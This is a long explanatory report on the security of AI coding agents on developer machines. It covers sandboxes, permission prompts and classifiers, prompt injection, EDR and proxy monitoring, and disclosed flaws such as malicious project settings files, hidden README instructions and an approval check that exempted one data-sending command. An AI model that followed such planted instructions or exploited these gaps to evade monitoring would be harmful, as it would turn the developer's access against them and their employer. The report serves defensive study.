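# AI Coding Agents on Developer Machines: Endpoint Detection, Network Defences and the Difficulty of Monitoring

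## How coding agents work on a developer's machine, and how such machines are defended

An AI coding agent is a program in which a language model plans a software task and carries it out by reading files, running commands and calling other services. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Cursor from Anysphere are among the best known. The developer types a request in ordinary language and the agent works on it, often for many minutes, on the developer's computer. Earlier coding assistants only produced text, which the developer had to copy into a file and run.

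Companies already monitor and restrict developers' computers. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software records what programs do on a computer, raises alerts and can block actions. Perimeter defences, such as firewalls, web proxies and data loss prevention, control traffic between an organisation's network and the outside. Both are meant to catch malicious programs and human intruders without interfering with employees' work. A coding agent is hard to classify because it is legitimate software that an employee started on purpose, but the employee does not choose its individual commands and may never read them.

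### The agent loop

*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) presents Ark, a small agent for teaching and research whose central loop takes 18 lines of Python. Commercial agents have far more code around the same loop.

The cycle begins with the developer's request. The agent program puts the request into a longer text, called the prompt, along with standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may call and a few facts about the machine, such as the current folder. The Codex prompt also lists the folders that commands may write to and the cases in which the model should ask the user first (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*).

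The agent program sends the prompt to the model, which usually runs on the provider's servers. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and its inputs. Codex's basic shell tool, for instance, takes a command, a working folder and a time limit. Because the model only returns text and cannot act on the laptop directly, the agent program there either carries out the tool call or rejects it.

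The agent program checks each proposed action against its permission rules, then allows it, holds it for approval or rejects it. An approved command runs as an ordinary process on the computer. The program captures the output, appends it to the prompt and calls the model again. This cycle repeats until the model replies with a message instead of a tool call. According to Bolin, a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Because the model keeps no memory between calls, Codex sends the whole conversation each time, including earlier commands and their output, and replaces it with a shorter version when it grows too long.

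Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a request to fix failing tests. Claude Code might run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. The model chooses each step after reading the result of the previous one instead of following a preset order, so the same request can lead to a different sequence of steps another time.

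### What the agent can reach

The model's tools determine whether the loop is harmless or powerful. Ark's model has five tools and can list files, read them, search them, run the project's tests and hand over a finished change. Claude Code and Codex give the model a shell, which lets it run the command-line programs on the machine.

Operating systems attach permissions to user accounts, and when one program starts another, the new process normally runs under the same account. The developer opens a terminal, the terminal starts the agent, the agent starts a shell, and the shell runs the command. The operating system treats all of these processes as the developer's. Anthropic tells users, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

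From the command line, a developer can reach the source code, private keys for servers and code repositories, cloud credentials and package-publishing tokens stored on the machine. A connection to the company network adds internal databases and build systems. Gumbley and Ryan point out in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain* that developers need elevated privileges for their work and feed components from many sources into production systems, so malicious code that gets in at this stage can do damage well beyond one laptop. An employer cannot simply remove the agent's access, because the agent needs some of it for legitimate work, such as a key to push a change or a password to query a test database.

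A sandbox is a set of restrictions, enforced by the operating system, on the files and network destinations that a program can reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex's sandbox, by default, limits writing to the current workspace and blocks network access. The version of Claude Code's sandbox described in Anthropic's *Sandboxing* also limits writing to the working folder, but by default it lets commands read most of the computer. It covers shell commands and any processes they start, while Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files go through the permission system instead.

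### MCP servers, skills and hooks

Developers extend their agents, and each kind of extension brings more code or more text into the loop.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to other software. An MCP server is a program that uses this standard to give an agent extra tools or data, such as the ability to search a ticket system or query a database. The application that contains the agent, called the host, opens the connections, controls their permissions and obtains the user's consent. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits, four times the figure at the start of the year.

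Some MCP servers run remotely, while others run as processes on the developer's laptop. Red Hat's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* warns that these local servers may execute any code. The agent's sandbox may not contain them. Bolin writes that Codex's sandbox applies only to the shell tool Codex provides, and that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own guardrails. When coding agents were new, Gumbley and Ryan criticised MCP for lacking authentication and tool integrity checks by default. The July 2026 version of MCP partly addresses this criticism by tightening authorisation.

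A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that teaches an agent a task. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes one for PDF forms. At startup, the agent loads only the skill's name and a short description. If a task requires the skill, the model reads the full instructions and can then run a bundled Python script that extracts the form's fields. The script's text does not have to enter the prompt, which saves space but also means the model can run code it has not read. Anthropic advises users to install skills only from trusted sources and to read the bundled files of any others first, because a malicious skill can direct the agent to send data out.

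Unlike a skill, a hook runs without the model choosing it. A hook is a command that an agent program runs automatically at a set point in a session, such as at the start or just before each tool call. A company can use a hook as a control, for example to inspect shell commands before they run and refuse a proposed deletion. Anthropic cautions in its reference page on hooks that command hooks run with the user's full permissions and can change or delete any file that the user can. A security product that records which program started which will attribute both a hook's commands and the model's chosen commands to the agent program.

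### Permission prompts, classifiers and bypass

A permission prompt asks the user to approve one action before the agent runs it. In Claude Code's Manual mode, prompts appear before most file edits, shell commands and network requests, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. A user may see dozens in an afternoon, and Anthropic acknowledges that repeated clicking can lead users to pay less attention to what they approve.

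One alternative is an action classifier, a separate model that allows or blocks each proposed action. Claude Code's version is called auto mode, and current releases start interactive terminal sessions in it unless a setting or an administrator overrides this. Explicit rules from the user or employer apply first. Most file reading and most edits inside the working folder then pass without review, and nearly everything else, mainly shell commands and network operations, goes to the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the classifier targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

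When Claude Code sends the request itself, the classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups such as file reads. It can therefore compare an action with what the user asked for. Claude Code removes the results of those calls so that hostile text in a file or web page cannot reach the classifier directly. Anthropic still warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety.

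Codex also has an optional automatic reviewer, but it evaluates only actions that already need approval, such as a command that must leave the sandbox. OpenAI notes that actions inside the sandbox continue without extra review. Codex therefore relies mainly on the sandbox boundary, while Claude Code's auto mode relies mainly on judging each command, though users can combine auto mode with the sandbox.

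Users can also turn on a permission-bypass mode, in which the agent acts without asking for approval. Claude Code still makes a few exceptions in this mode. By default, for example, it asks for approval or refuses when it recognises a deletion command as aimed at the home folder. Anthropic tells users to reserve the mode for isolated environments, such as containers or virtual machines without internet access, and an administrator can disable it for a whole organisation. Codex's full-access option removes both the approvals and the sandbox, and OpenAI marks it as not recommended.

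### Prompt injection

Bypass mode is risky partly because some of the agent's instructions may come from someone other than its user. Prompt injection is text that gets an agent to follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. It works because the agent loop puts the developer's request, file contents, error messages and web pages into one prompt as text. Codex labels messages by role, with system messages ranking highest, but these labels only influence how much weight the model gives each message, and nothing on the computer stops the model from obeying an instruction it finds in a file.

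*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 128 papers and distinguishes several routes of attack. In direct prompt injection, the attacker controls part of the user's own input, such as a passage the user pastes in. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in a document or web page and waits for an agent to retrieve them, without dealing with the agent or its user. Attackers can also hide instructions in the names and descriptions of tools. Coding agents constantly read project documentation, bug reports and replies from MCP servers, so they are highly exposed to indirect injection. Kim and colleagues name unauthorised code execution and tampering with the workspace as the primary risks for coding agents.

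An agent hijacked by indirect injection is an example of what computer security has long called a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. The attacker needs no account on the laptop, no stolen password and perhaps no malicious file, because the agent already has the developer's account.

### How endpoint detection works

Older antivirus software compares files with a list of known malicious ones. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software also keeps a running record of activity, so it can flag attacks that involve no known malicious file, and investigators can reconstruct events afterwards.

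The sensor, the component that records activity, runs with high privileges and receives notifications from the operating system. When a process starts, the sensor records the program's location, its command line, the user account and the process that started it. It also records when programs create, change or delete files. Reads are so frequent that products tend to log them only for selected files, such as password stores. For a network connection, the sensor records the process that opened it, the destination address and often the domain name. It does not normally keep the contents of files or network traffic.

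EDR assembles a process tree, which records which program started which. Mail programs routinely open word processors, but a word processor that starts a command shell, which starts a script interpreter, which contacts an unfamiliar server, is a classic sign of a malicious document, even though every program in the chain may be a standard part of the system.

EDR also checks files by computing a fingerprint of a program's contents and looking up how common the file is, how long it has been around and whether anyone has found it malicious. Code signing adds the publisher's cryptographic signature, which shows who released a program and that nobody has altered it since. These checks work best on compiled programs. When a Python interpreter runs a script, the signature covers only the interpreter, and a person or a model may have written the script a minute earlier.

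Behavioural rules cover part of that gap by detecting patterns of actions rather than known malicious files. Vendors commonly label these rules with categories from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. ATT&CK groups techniques by purpose, including execution, persistence (arranging to survive a restart), credential access, discovery (surveying the machine and its network) and exfiltration (taking data out). The label describes what an action would be for if an attacker had performed it, but does not show that the action is malicious. ATT&CK has entries that also match routine work, such as an administrator listing user accounts or a developer running scripts.

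A rule's setting determines what happens when it fires. A silent rule only adds a record to the log. Other rules raise an alert for the security operations centre (SOC), the team that investigates an organisation's security alerts. A blocking rule prevents the action or ends the process. The choice depends largely on false alarms. Suppose a company has 1,000 computers, each of which starts 20,000 processes a day, and a rule wrongly matches one start in a million. That rule produces 20 false alerts a day, and in blocking mode it would interrupt somebody's work 20 times. Security teams therefore tend to keep rules for ambiguous patterns silent and to block only where an innocent explanation is unlikely, so the log can hold many records even when the SOC has received no alerts.

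### Firewalls, proxies and the trusted machine

A firewall allows or blocks connections based on address, port and direction. Office firewalls usually block connections that start outside the network and allow most that start inside, especially web traffic. A web proxy makes web connections on a computer's behalf and can block destinations by name or category. Nearly all web traffic is encrypted, so an ordinary proxy gets the hostname, the time and the amount of data, but not the content. Some companies have the proxy decrypt traffic, inspect it and re-encrypt it, which requires installing the company's own certificate on every machine. Data loss prevention (DLP) software searches outgoing data for material that should stay inside the company, such as card numbers or documents marked as sensitive. It needs readable content, so it runs either at a decrypting proxy or on the laptop before the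 data is encrypted.

Companies treat outbound connections permissively because they assume that traffic from a trusted machine is mostly trustworthy. The company issued the laptop and an employee logged in to it, so the laptop's requests to the web get a lighter check than an outsider's request to enter the network. Zero-trust designs drop part of this assumption by checking the user and the device again at each internal service, but a program running in the employee's logged-in session can often pass those checks too.

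An egress allowlist names the only outside destinations that a program may contact. Codex offers one for commands once the user has turned on network access. No outside destination is open until a rule allows it, and a rule that denies a domain overrides one that allows it. Allowlists suit a server that contacts a few known systems. They are harder to apply to development, which uses package registries, code hosts, documentation sites and cloud services every day, and some of the necessary destinations accept uploads from anybody. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as GitHub's can let data leave. The proxy built into Claude Code's sandbox checks the hostname that a program supplies but does not decrypt the traffic, so by itself it cannot distinguish a download of public code from an upload of private code to the same site.

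### One failing test, three sets of records

A harmless task can involve all of these systems. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a test that fails because the code uses an outside package missing from the machine. The agent runs the test, finds the package's name in the error, adds it to the manifest (the file that lists a project's outside packages), installs the package with the package manager and reruns the test, which now passes.

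The permission check applies when the agent tries to install the package. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the developer is shown the command and asked to approve it. In auto mode, the classifier by default allows the installation of packages already declared in the project's manifest. It is less clear whether this covers a package that the agent itself added moments earlier, and the classifier bases its decision partly on the request to fix the test. In its default configuration, Codex asks for approval because the command needs network access.

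Meanwhile, the computer's EDR sensor and the company's web proxy keep their own records. The table assumes a typical sensor and a proxy that does not decrypt traffic.

| Step | Agent program | EDR sensor | Network proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and first model call | The developer's words and the model's reply | A connection from the agent to the model provider | The provider's hostname, time and data volume |
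| First test run | The command and the error naming the package | A shell and a test runner start beneath the agent | Nothing |
| Edit to the manifest | The new line and the error that prompted it | At most, a change to a project file | Nothing |
| Installation | The command, any approval and the output | A package manager starts, perhaps with an installation script; many new files; a connection to the registry | The registry's hostname and a download |
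| Second test run | The passing result | A shell and a test runner start again | Nothing |

The package installation is the step most likely to trigger an EDR rule. A program starts a shell, the shell fetches code from the internet, and some of that code may run immediately. This sequence resembles two ATT&CK techniques, running commands through an interpreter and bringing in tools from outside. It also resembles a developer installing a package by hand, except that the process tree then contains no agent.

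Few of these records include the developer's request, which explains the whole sequence. The agent program and the model provider have it, as does the auto-mode classifier when one is running. The EDR sensor has command lines that include the package's name but not the reason for wanting it. That reason may be on the same disk, where Claude Code saves each message, tool call and result in a plain text file, according to Anthropic. But a sensor that logs only the writing of that file does not record its contents. Codex sends the conversation with every model call, so the developer's words and the earlier commands would pass repeatedly through a decrypting proxy, with only the model's full reasoning under a further layer of encryption. To use them, the company would need software that can pick out the request and match it to the processes on the laptop, which is a different job from checking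 hostnames or searching for card numbers.

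## The argument from design: why these defences may not work on agents

EDR software and web proxies record much of what a coding agent does, but rarely the request that explains it. At RSAC 2026, a large annual security conference, Oded Vanunu, a researcher at the security company Check Point, made the stronger claim that Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Google's Gemini CLI have undone decades of progress in protecting employees' computers. daily.dev's *How AI Coding Tools Crushed the Endpoint Security Fortress* describes his argument, summarising a report in the trade publication Dark Reading.

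Before coding agents, an outsider who wanted to attack a laptop usually had to get a malicious program onto it, and security vendors built their products to make that difficult. A coding agent is already on the laptop. An employee installed it, a known company released it, and it needs wide access to files and commands to be useful. An attacker only has to influence what the agent does, and can do so with plain text. Vanunu's team found that attackers can put malicious instructions in configuration files, the text files that hold a project's settings. A malware scanner then has little to match, because the file is text and the program that acts on it is genuine.

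The team also disclosed six vulnerabilities in these tools, so the route from text to action was not just theoretical. But the vulnerabilities do not show what an EDR product would have recorded while someone exploited them. Vanunu also leaves some room for defending the laptop, and recommends that companies look for unapproved AI tools, sandbox the agents' shell commands and treat configuration files as code.

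Check Point has a commercial interest in this argument. CIO and Leader's *Check Point Launches AI Defense Plane to Secure the Agentic Enterprise* reports the company's announcement of a product for governing what AI systems connect to and do. *Your EDR is Blind to the Agentic Frontier* (2026) also comes from a security vendor, Palo Alto Networks. Companies selling new products have a reason to emphasise the weaknesses of older defences, and words like "invisible" and "blind" can mean several things.

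### What "EDR cannot see agents" could mean

"May not work" could mean that the sensor does not record the event, that the sensor records it but the SOC receives no alert, or that the SOC receives an alert but nobody can tell whether the user wanted the action.

Some events do go unrecorded. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) presents a tool for finding unapproved agents on company computers. It excludes agents inside virtual machines, containers and WSL (the Linux environment in Windows), because software on the host cannot observe their processes or network connections. An EDR sensor on the host has the same limitation, so the company would also need a sensor inside each of these environments. Even when an agent runs directly on the host, hostile text may reach the model without leaving a trace, although the sensor normally records the commands that follow.

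A recorded event may still match no rule, or match one that the security team has not set to raise alerts. An agent that opens a project and starts a few familiar developer tools could therefore go unnoticed. But other everyday agent actions give the SOC too many alerts. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* reports, from the company's own endpoint data, that these actions trigger behavioural rules written for human intruders.

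The last reading is about telling harmful actions from ordinary ones. *ADR* (2026), which describes a system for detecting attacks on companies' agents, finds that EDR records files, processes and network traffic well but lacks the context for why an action occurs. The paper calls it impossible to distinguish an agent that sends credentials to an outsider from one that saves a configuration file. That is too strong as a general claim, because a connection to a server already known to belong to an attacker would reveal many thefts. The claim is more convincing when the program, the action and the destination are all part of the developer's daily work.

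Each reading needs its own evidence. Product documentation can show which events a sensor can record, and alert counts can show which rules fire when agents run. Only experiments or cases with a known outcome can show whether an analyst would judge an alert correctly. Progress on one problem can also worsen another. A company that turns silent rules into alerts to avoid missing something will give its analysts more alerts that they cannot judge.

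### The confused deputy

A complete and accurate record can fail to show that anything went wrong. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives an example from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers ran a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler collected statistics in a file in its own system directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to files in that directory, which also held the billing records.

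One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for its debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write to the file and let it overwrite the contents. Tymshare lost its billing information. A log would have shown a legitimate program, started by a legitimate customer, writing to a file it had permission to change.

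Hardy traces the loss to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler ran with the customer's permissions and also had its own permission to write to the system directory, but it could not specify which it was using for a given write. Refusing to write to any file in the system directory would have blocked users who had good reasons to write there, and checking for the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a way for programs to choose between two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. The rules for opening a file eventually contained fourteen logical operators, and each change to them either broke a working program by adding a restriction or opened a hole in a secure one by adding a permission.

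Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a resource and grants permission to use it. A customer would hand the compiler a capability for the output file. A customer with no right to change the billing file could not hand over a capability for it.

A coding agent usually gets its authority mainly from the developer's account, but it reads text from many authors. To keep the author of a bug report from using that authority, the agent program would have to establish which text led to which action. Capabilities have a different problem. Tymshare's customer named the output file, but a developer who asks an agent to make a failing test pass does not list the files, packages and services the repair will need, so a person or program has to work them out from the request.

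### Principles for containing an untrusted program

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out several of computer security's general rules for limiting what an untrusted program can do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, universities and security firms, applies this approach to agents. It treats the language model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats any process, and calls for controls outside the model at every point where the agent reads files, runs commands, uses the network or changes stored data. The controls should hold whether a harmful action comes from an attacker, a mistake or the model's own aims.

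Least privilege means that a program should run with no more permissions than its job requires. An agent with the developer's full access breaks this rule on nearly every task. Narrower permissions are harder to set for an agent than for a phone app, because the agent's job changes with each request and sometimes in the middle of one. The app's maker knows its purpose in advance and can choose permissions from a fixed list.

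Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every protected object. A reference monitor makes these checks and allows or refuses each action according to a policy. One gap in the checks can be enough for an attack to succeed. The 2026 paper describes a flaw in Claude Code's approval check, which covered many commands that could send data to unknown destinations but exempted one. Hidden text in a code file could induce the agent to send secrets out through that command. Limiting the agent's direct connections is also not enough if a shared service will make connections on its behalf, because that service can itself become a confused deputy. EDR rules that only log or raise alerts do not provide mediation, because they let the action go ahead.

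The trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for the system to be secure, including the operating system, the sandbox, the policy and the reference monitor. Tamper resistance means that untrusted programs cannot alter it. ChatGPT's desktop app broke this rule by letting text from outside documents or websites enter its stored memories, which the app treated as the user's own preferences. On a developer's laptop, an EDR sensor with higher privileges than the user is comparatively well protected, but an agent with the user's permissions may be able to edit a session log in the user's own folder.

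Controlled information flow limits where data can go after a program has legitimately read it. An agent may need a database password to run a test and a connection to a code host to submit a finished change, but the password should never go to the code host. A system can enforce this by labelling data and tracking the labels. A language model makes tracking difficult because any part of its input may affect any part of its output. To be safe, the system has to give the output the labels of everything in the prompt. Before long, every piece of data has every label, and the labels no longer distinguish one piece of data from another.

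*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* sorts eleven reported attacks by the security principles they violated. All eleven violated information flow, six violated least privilege, three violated complete mediation and two violated tamper resistance. Two also exploited what the paper calls the human weak link, for example a user who approves a prompt without understanding it. The sorting is loose. For the attack on ChatGPT's memories, the paper's table omits least privilege but its discussion includes it. The researchers also chose the attacks and already knew how each one worked. The exercise is therefore better evidence that old principles can explain these failures than that a company could have used them to prevent the attacks.

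The paper acknowledges that they are difficult to apply. It describes a "semantic gap" between the level at which people state a policy and the level at which a computer can enforce it. An operating system can control which folders a browser writes to, and the browser can control which cookies go to which site because it has information about websites. Agents turn a request in English directly into low-level actions, with no such layers in between. A rule such as "do not share sensitive data" therefore has to become rules about particular files and destinations, and somebody must decide which data is sensitive. A second language model could make that decision, as Claude Code's action classifier does for individual actions, but then the component enforcing the policy would itself be unpredictable and open to manipulation. The paper accepts such models as an additional layer but not as the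 only defence.

Companies use EDR partly because prevention is this hard. Saltzer and Schroeder also considered reliably recording a breach instead of preventing it. They compared this to keeping papers in a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. A thief can get at the papers, but the damage to the cabinet reveals the theft. They noted that computer systems rarely used this approach, because a break-in usually causes no physical damage and a clever attacker can undo the other traces. A well-protected sensor makes traces harder to erase. It helps less with a confused deputy, which uses valid permissions and so leaves no sign of a break-in.

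### How harmless agents weaken an alert

An alert is useful to the extent that it changes the probability of an attack. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, has a simple form in odds:

**posterior odds of an attack = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior odds are the odds that activity is an attack rather than harmless before the alert, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the alert during an attack divided by its probability during harmless activity.

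Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions, or one in 50,000. Even if a detector flags every intrusive record and wrongly flags only one harmless record in 100,000, only about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, about 2% are real. Missing some intrusions affects this share much less. If the first detector flags only 70% of the intrusive records, about 58% of its alarms are still real.

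Agents increase the number of alerts from harmless sessions. The numbers in this example are invented. A company finds one attack for every 1,000 harmless sessions on its developers' machines. One of its behavioural rules fires in 90% of attacks and 0.09% of harmless sessions, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1,000. The developers then adopt agents, which take part in half of the harmless sessions, and the rule fires in 18% of those. The rule now fires in about 9% of all harmless sessions, so the likelihood ratio falls to about 10.

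| Invented example | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts from 1,000 attacks | 900 | 900 |
| Alerts from 1,000,000 harmless sessions | 900 | About 90,000 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1,000 | About 10 |
| Posterior odds of an attack | 1 to 1 | About 1 to 100 |
| Share of alerts that are attacks | 50% | About 1% |

The rule fires on as many attacks as before, so a test that used only attack samples would show no decline. The SOC's analysts would notice at once, because they would have to go through about 100 false alerts for each real one. Axelsson cites research on operators of power stations and paper mills which suggests that most people stop trusting an alarm when only half of its warnings are false.

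Real endpoint data show the same kind of change, but not its size. On the machines Sophos monitored, actions that have long been "high-signal to defenders", such as decrypting saved browser passwords, often came from a developer's coding assistant (The Hacker News, 2026). Counting those alerts helps estimate only one of the two rates in the likelihood ratio. The other is how often the same rules fire during attacks. In a separate review of a year's casework, Sophos confirmed 34 of 86 cases tagged for AI as adversarial activity and found that 25 were harmless developer tools. Those proportions can't be used as the posterior odds of an attack when a given rule fires, because they describe only cases that had already reached Sophos' response service.

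Another approach is to learn what is normal for a program and flag departures from it. Axelsson notes that this method promises to detect abuse of legitimate privileges, which is how a hijacked agent does harm. It works best when normal behaviour is narrow, as it is for most traditional software, which Kim and colleagues describe as following largely pre-programmed workflows. An agent's legitimate work is more varied, and a profile broad enough to cover all of it may also cover much of what an attacker would do.

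### What context can restore

The likelihood ratio of 10 applies when an analyst has only the alert. Other evidence can raise the odds further or lower them.

The process tree already supplies some of it. In the invented example, suppose that attacks are equally common with and without agents, and that the rule fires in 90% of both kinds. In sessions without an agent, the likelihood ratio is still 1,000, and an alert still means even odds of an attack. In sessions with an agent, the ratio is 5 and the odds are 1 to 200. Separating the two groups therefore keeps the rule useful for human activity, provided that the company can tell which sessions contain an agent. *AgentSight* (2025), a monitoring system, does this by tracking process creation and keeping only the events from the agent or its descendants. Finding an unfamiliar agent is harder. *Detecting Shadow AI* argues that behaviour alone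 cannot separate agents from other software on a developer's machine, where many programs keep a connection open and run commands. Ignoring all alerts from known agents would be a poor solution, since it would also mean ignoring alerts from agents that had been hijacked.

For the remaining sessions, a detector can check whether the agent's actions fit the developer's request. *ADR* reconstructs the request, the agent's reasoning and the order of its actions from the files that Cursor, Cline and Claude Code keep on the laptop. The order matters because opening a password file straight after an unfamiliar web page is more suspicious than opening one at the start of a database test.

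Suppose, again with invented numbers, that among agent sessions in which the rule has fired, 80% of attacks contain an action unrelated to the request, compared with 0.4% of harmless sessions. Such an action has a likelihood ratio of 200 and brings the odds of an attack from 1 to 200 back to even. The result depends heavily on how closely harmless agents keep to their instructions. Sophos notes that agents respond to failures by trying alternative approaches, and some of those will look unrelated to the task. If 10% of harmless sessions contain such an action, the ratio is only 8 and the odds improve only to 1 to 25.

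Requests are also often vague. "Get the build working" could justify installing software, changing settings or reading credentials, so comparing an agent's actions with the request may reveal little about whether they are malicious. The agent's written reasoning gives more detail, but it comes from the same model that an attacker may have manipulated, and the local files that hold it may be less protected than an EDR sensor's records. An attacker can also plan for the comparison by hiding instructions in a software library's documentation. The agent may read them just when the developer has asked it to install that library, and a harmful installation step would then fit the request.

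## Reported vulnerabilities: project files that act as commands

A project's settings file is a more reliable route for an attacker than hostile text in a library's documentation. The text does harm only if the model reads and follows it, whereas the agent program acts on settings without involving the model. In February 2026, Check Point published three such flaws in Claude Code, all of which Anthropic had already fixed.

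A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone cross a boundary the product was supposed to enforce. Researchers usually report one privately, give the vendor time to fix it and then publish the details. Many vulnerabilities receive a severity score from 0 to 10 and a number in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue, a public list that companies use to check whether their software is affected.

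### Settings that took effect too early

Claude Code can keep a project's settings in a file inside the project, so developers who download the project get the team's hooks and MCP servers without setting them up by hand. But anyone who can change the project's files can also change what Claude Code does on a colleague's laptop. Claude Code therefore asks users whether they trust a folder when they first open it.

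*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three ways this question failed to protect the user. The first involved hooks. According to the trust dialog, Claude Code might execute files "with your permission", so the researchers expected another prompt before any hook ran. Instead, their harmless test hook ran as soon as they accepted the dialog. Anthropic responded with a more explicit warning.

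The second flaw made that warning ineffective for MCP servers, because a project's settings could approve the project's own servers and Claude Code started them before the user had answered the dialog. In the third flaw, Claude Code sent network requests before the user had answered, and the project's settings could redirect them. The requests contained the user's API key, a secret that identifies a paying account to Anthropic's service.

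| Boundary that failed | Reported | Repaired | Published by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate approval before hooks run | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 | Advisory, 29 August 2025 |
| Consent before MCP servers start | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | CVE-2025-59536, 3 October 2025 |
| Consent before network requests | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 | CVE-2026-21852, 21 January 2026 |

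The fixes took between 19 and 61 days, and Check Point waited until 25 February 2026 to publish the details. TechRadar gives severity scores of 8.7 for the MCP flaw and 5.3 for the API key flaw. The second score looks low beside Check Point's assessment. Donenfeld and Vanunu argue that an attacker with a stolen key could do wider damage than one who controls a single laptop, because the key could give access to files that a whole team shares in Anthropic's cloud.

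Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* traces three early flaws in Claude Code to the program reading a project's settings at startup before it asked whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed each one by postponing reading and acting on those settings until the user had agreed. It advises other developers to treat opening a project like a request from the internet, even though the files are already on the local disk.

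These are probably the same three flaws, but Anthropic names neither Check Point nor the CVEs. The two accounts also differ about when the hook ran. Anthropic says it ran before the trust prompt, while Check Point's researchers had already clicked to accept. If Check Point is right, postponing the settings would not have been enough, because the user had agreed before the hook ran. In that case, the user misunderstood what the agreement covered, and only a clearer warning or a separate prompt could correct that.

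The repaired version still relies on the user to judge a whole project at once. Donenfeld and Vanunu point out that an attacker who took over one developer's account could add malicious settings to a company's internal project, which the developer's colleagues would have good reason to trust.

### What a scanner or sensor has to go on

A malicious settings file is hard to tell from a harmless one, because a hook that tidies code after each edit and a hook that starts an attacker's program use the same format and option names. Checking the file's fingerprint does not help much, since settings differ between projects and unfamiliar files are normal. A scanner could search for suspicious commands, but many commands that would be alarming in one project are routine in another. Human review is also unreliable because, according to Donenfeld and Vanunu, developers think of these files as metadata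 and rarely review them as carefully as code.

A scanner has even less to match when the instructions are in plain English. Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub connector that is itself sound and passes malware checks, but then loads a hostile README, a project's introductory document, into the model's prompt. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) reports a demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN, an AI security programme, in which a seemingly clean project exposed a Claude Code user to prompt injection and credential theft.

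EDR provides more evidence because it records actions, but a malicious hook and a harmless one look much alike in the process tree. The sensor does not normally log a click in the trust dialog, so the record does not show whether a command ran before the user accepted.

The API key flaw did not need a new process. Claude Code opened an encrypted connection, as it does throughout the day, and only the destination was unusual. A company could set a rule for unexpected destinations if it knew every legitimate address for its model traffic, including any gateway of its own.

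The attacker's next steps may be much easier to detect. Check Point's researchers first used the hook and MCP flaws to open the calculator, which no EDR product should flag, and then to take remote control of the test machine. Behavioural rules have long covered a shell that takes commands from an outside server, whichever program started it. Donenfeld and Vanunu do not report running any EDR product during these tests, so their report does not show whether one would have raised an alert or stopped the attack at that point.

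### Related flaws in other agents

Other coding tools had similar vulnerabilities. The Hacker News (2025) reported that in December 2025 the researcher Ari Marzouk disclosed more than 30 vulnerabilities, 24 of them with CVE numbers, under the name IDEsaster. The vulnerabilities combined prompt injection with legitimate features of code editors. Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published in July 2026, found that six coding assistants could reach files outside the project because they did not properly check which file a name in the project actually pointed to. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published in September 2026, found that four agents requested the reviewed version of a plugin (an installable package of extensions) but did not check that they had received it.

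Marzouk found the same attack patterns in every AI-assisted editor he tested. Tom's Hardware's *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an 'IDEsaster'* traces the problem to editor features that predate agents. A feature that is safe when only a person can trigger it can become unsafe when a model that reads untrusted text can trigger it too. This also makes the EDR record harder to interpret, because the final step of an attack may be something the editor does every day.

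Vendors disagreed about whether Wiz had found a vulnerability. Google deployed a fix on 22 May 2026, Amazon on 27 May and Cursor on 5 June. Amazon's fix installs automatically unless the customer's network settings block it, so a strict firewall could keep the vulnerable version in use. The makers of Augment and Windsurf had acknowledged the reports but had not announced a fix when Wiz published its findings on 8 July.

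Anthropic rejected the report as "outside our current threat model", meaning that it was not among the attacks Claude Code was designed to prevent. The user had trusted the folder and then approved the edit. Wiz answered that consent requires accurate information. In its test of Claude Code, the model identified the real target in its reasoning, but the permission prompt showed only the harmless-looking name. Wiz's argument is stronger, because the program could easily have displayed the real target, whereas the user would have had to look for it.

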